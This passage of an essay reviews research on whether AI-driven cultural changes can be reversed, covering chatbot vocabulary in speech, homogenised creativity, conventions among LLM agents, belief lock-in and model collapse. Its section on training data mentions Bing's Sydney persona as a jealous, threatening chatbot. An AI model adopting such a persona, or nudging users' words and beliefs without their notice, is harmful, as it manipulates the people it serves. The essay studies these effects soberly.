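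The critic can point out that English still hasn't returned to its 2022 state. "Delve" now makes readers suspect machine writing, which it didn't before, and people probably say it less than they would if ChatGPT had never existed. This is a very small example of the argument about memory. But anyone whose only worry was that ChatGPT would make everybody say "delve" now has little reason to worry.

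Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", were still more common than expected in the most recent recordings. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common after its release (13 clearly) and 8 became less common (2 clearly). If the words that stayed are the ones nobody made fun of, that would fit Sahoo's claim that people don't reverse changes they fail to notice, but the podcast data don't test that claim directly.

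An experiment by the same team suggests that people often do fail to notice. In it, 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. The researchers assigned the synonyms at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Three minutes is too short to show how long people keep such words, and nobody tried to get the participants to drop them.

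### Whether people's ideas stay alike

People who use AI for creative work often end up with similar ideas, even when AI improves each person's ideas. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts it at about a third of a standard deviation. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), which discusses the review, the effect was stronger when the task narrowed the range of possible answers. De Rooij and Biskjaer also thought that some of the similarity "may persist beyond co-creative episodes".

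The best way to test for persistence is to let people use an AI system for a while and then take it away. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this with 61 students in an early experiment, reported in *When ChatGPT is gone*. On the first day, all the students worked alone on tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. For the next five days, 31 used ChatGPT while the other 30 continued without it. Everyone worked alone again on day 7 and about a month later.

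The ChatGPT group produced much more creative answers while they had its help, and fell back to roughly the level of the other group when they lost it. The researchers also used a language model to score how similar the answers within each group were, with higher scores meaning more alike:

| | Without ChatGPT | ChatGPT group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody using ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
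| Average of days 2 to 6 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Day 7, nobody using ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Day 30, nobody using ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

More than half of the extra similarity had therefore disappeared by both later tests. Liu and colleagues emphasize what remained and conclude that ChatGPT has a lasting effect on the diversity of ideas. The evidence for this is shaky. A fading effect should be smaller after a month than after a day, but this gap was larger. Another measure, of how spread out the answers were, showed no difference between the groups on day 7 and a clear one on day 30. The students also had a different object to think about in most sessions, which may explain some of the change. The experiment did test for recovery, which was substantial but perhaps incomplete.

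*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), a later set of randomised experiments, also had a test phase in which everyone worked unaided. In that phase, people who had practised without AI had more original ideas, on average, than people who had practised with it, and were better at finding a word that connected several others. This result is worse for AI than the one from the students, whose unaided creativity was about as good as the other group's. It also concerns people's abilities, which probably matter more to a defender of retained agency than the similarity between lists of uses for a sponge.

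People may be able to prevent much of the similarity by using AI at a different stage. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI system, and some thought of their own metaphor and let the system help them explain it. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, with higher numbers again meaning more alike.

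| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps explain people's own ideas | 0.426 | 0.409 |

When writers supplied the ideas themselves, nearly all the variety remained, although their explanations drifted toward a common style. But writers may have little reason to work this way, because a separate panel of 351 people generally rated individual writers as more creative when AI had supplied the ideas. A writer who gave up that help would get lower ratings, while most of the benefit of greater variety would go to everyone else. As with the newspaper readers who all moved to an AI news feed, the change could be hard to undo even if going back were technically simple.

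Dong and Yakura didn't withdraw the AI, so their experiment can't show how well the writers would have recovered. They also had three language models play the parts of the real participants, using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated group wrote less varied metaphors than every human group, and the best model's metaphors were about 75 percent as diverse as those of the people who wrote without AI. So if a country's writers all came to think alike, it could not restore the lost variety by having these models imitate a more varied population.

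Better models might cause less similarity. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the similarity is a temporary fault of a young technology or built into how language models work. If it is temporary, part of the change could reverse without anyone trying, as may have happened with "delve".

### Overturning a convention

The most direct test of whether cultural change can be undone comes from simulations with no people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied groups of AI agents that played a simple naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could usually remember only its last five rounds and had no information that it was part of a group. The agents still settled on a single letter,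 and with most of the models they did so within about 15 rounds.

Some letters won more often than others. When the choice was between Q and M, single agents with no memory picked each about half the time, but groups settled on M more often. The preference appeared only when the agents interacted, so a developer who tested them one at a time would have missed it.

The researchers then started groups in complete agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other, to see how many of these committed agents it would take to convert the rest. Converting a group from the weaker letter to the stronger one took fewer committed agents than the reverse. The share needed ranged from 2 percent (one agent out of 48) to 67 percent (16 out of 24), depending on the model and the direction of change. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In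 a comparable experiment with people, about 25 percent was enough.

This is another example of hysteresis. A regulator who wanted to know how reversible a convention was would have to examine separately how hard it was to abandon, because how easily people adopted it could be misleading. Difficulty in reversing it would still matter only if the convention were harmful, and saying M instead of Q harms nobody.

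The agents also provide an exception to the critic's premise. Suppose a group switches from Q to M and back again, and the experimenters then remove the committed agents. After a few more rounds, every agent would remember only successful rounds with Q, as at the start. The group could return completely to its earlier state because its members forget everything else. Ashery and colleagues don't treat the agents as stand-ins for people, and one good reason not to is that people don't forget so completely.

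### When users and models learn from each other

AI developers train models on what people write, and people then read what the models write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make a whole population confident of something false, and supports the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate the same quantity. Each person has some evidence of their own and also consults the system, which bases its answer on everyone's opinions. People treat the answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions coming back to them. With *N* participants, including the system, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of an old opinion by

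(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Here λ₁ is how much the system trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the system. If the number of people times λ₁ times λ₂ is greater than 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, so even quite sceptical users could settle on a false answer.

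Qiu and colleagues formally define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but in their equations it lasts only as long as people trust the system. If people halved their trust, the product would fall from 1.21 to 0.605, and old opinions would lose weight on every trip. After 50 trips at 1.21, the accumulated weight would take about 19 trips at 0.605 to shrink back to where it began. If trust stayed low, people's own evidence would then gradually lead them to the truth. The equations don't address how likely people are to lose that trust when everyone around them agrees with the system.

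The simulation used 100 AI agents with opinions taken from an internet forum, on subjects such as whether a falling population would be good for future generations. Another AI system summarised the agents' opinions and presented the summary to them as expert advice. On all four subjects, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one end of the range. The researchers acknowledge that lock-in requires beliefs to resist new evidence against them, but they didn't then give the agents any such evidence. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether the opinions could diverge again.

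The real conversations come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 exchanges between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted users' ideas, concentrating on morality, politics and religion, and measured how closely related they were. Over the year, the ideas became less diverse among people using GPT-4 but more diverse among people using GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity also turned downward each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden turn at those dates is some evidence that the new versions had an effect.

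Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. When they followed the most active users individually, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The records also contain only what people typed, which may not reflect what they believed. Someone who finds that a new version is good at summarising sermons may ask about religion more often without changing their religious views. Nobody withdrew the chatbot or tried to restore the earlier variety, so the WildChat data can't show whether these drops would be easy to undo.

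### Removing something from the training data

Something can also persist in the training data for new models after people have lost interest in it. Sydney, the Bing Chat persona, may be an example. According to Sahoo, researchers could also draw it out of other companies' models. Microsoft soon curbed the persona in its own product by limiting how long users could chat, but other developers could still collect the published conversations.

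Nobody seems to have tested how much the conversations contributed to the behaviour of those other models. Sahoo relies on a 2023 post by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, which offers little evidence about models trained since. A language model trained on enough romances and thrillers might be able to produce a jealous, threatening chatbot persona without any text about Sydney. To find out, a developer could train two similar models, one with the published conversations and one without, and compare how readily each produces the persona. It also matters whether a model adopts the persona unasked, because playing it on request is no cause for concern.

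If the conversations are responsible, the difficulty of undoing their influence depends on who is trying. Microsoft could restrict Bing in days, and another developer could filter the conversations out before training its next model. Removing every copy from the internet would be nearly impossible.

Restoring lost variety requires developers to keep old text instead of removing it. Researchers use "model collapse" for the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. For example, suppose 1 in every 1,000 human sentences contains a certain idiom, and a model learns to use it at exactly that rate. If a developer trains the next model on only 1,000 of that model's sentences, the chance that none of them contains the idiom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, the next model would never learn it, and neither would any model trained only on the next model's output.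 The developer could repair the loss by putting the original human sentences back into the training data, but if no copy of them survived, the idiom would be gone from that line of models for good.

Other researchers had hoped that human language would keep models from drifting by supplying fresh variety. Yakura and colleagues argue that people can no longer supply it independently, since they have begun to pick up the models' words. That is a good point about new text, but ChatGPT can't have influenced anything people wrote before it existed. Developers who keep those older archives can go back to them, much as the revivers of Hebrew went back to the Bible. They would face a difficulty similar to the revivers', because a model trained only on old text would contain nothing about the events and slang of later years.

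### The four tests applied

Three of these changes affected people directly, and the four tests give noticeably different answers about them. Reversibility here is a matter of degree.

| | ChatGPT's words in speech | Similar ideas after using AI | Less varied ideas in messages to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Little concern about "delve", more about words that stayed | Some concern: recovery was large but perhaps incomplete | Evidence missing: nobody tested recovery |
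| Legitimacy | Some concern: 97 percent of participants in the experiment didn't notice the influence | Some concern: a person can refuse the tool, but can't refuse its effect on everyone else | Evidence missing: nobody knows what users noticed or could refuse |
| Endorsement | Evidence mostly missing, though speakers may have turned against "delve" | Probably little concern for individuals, but nobody asked about the loss of variety | Evidence missing |
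| Retained agency | Little concern: speakers can choose other words once they notice | Disputed: one experiment found unaided ability unchanged, another found it worse | Evidence missing |
| Do the verdicts differ? | Yes: legitimacy is stricter than retained agency | Yes: endorsement is more lenient than reversibility | Can't tell |

The tests differ most clearly on the vocabulary people picked up from chatbots. Almost nobody agreed to take words from a chatbot, and hardly anyone in the experiment could have objected, because they didn't know it was happening. By a legitimacy test, this looks like a minor form of manipulation, even if the chatbot's makers didn't intend it. By the other tests, it is about as worrying as picking up a phrase from a colleague. Most people would probably side with the other tests, because so little is at stake. They might not if chatbots passed on political opinions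 just as unnoticed, but the experiment tested only nouns, verbs and adjectives.

When people's ideas become more similar, the reversibility test gives a warning that approval misses, although the warning rests mainly on 61 students and one measurement a month later. A writer whose metaphors get better marks has reason to approve of the AI system's help, just as many users gave a thumbs up to conversations that had misled them. The loss of variety is spread across the group, so no writer can see it in their own work alone. To find out whether writers endorse that loss, researchers would have to show them their collective results and then ask what they thought, which none of these experiments did.

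None of the studies measured reachability in Krakovna and colleagues' sense, or anything close to it. They measured how similar people's words or ideas had become, but a group can sound alike and still be able to produce something different when it wants to. A group can also vary a great deal while losing that ability, if the variety comes only from older members who remember how they did things before.

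The missing entries in the last column would not be very hard to fill. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that changes a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users, to measure the effect on their beliefs. To test whether that effect can be reversed, they would also need to switch the changes off for half of those users after some months and keep measuring both halves. If the two halves still held similar beliefs a year later, that would be better evidence of lasting change than anything now available. If they quickly diverged, the fear of lock-in would look weaker. But these users would be living among friends and colleagues whose chatbots had never changed, and recovery might be much slower in a country where everyone had used the same chatbot.
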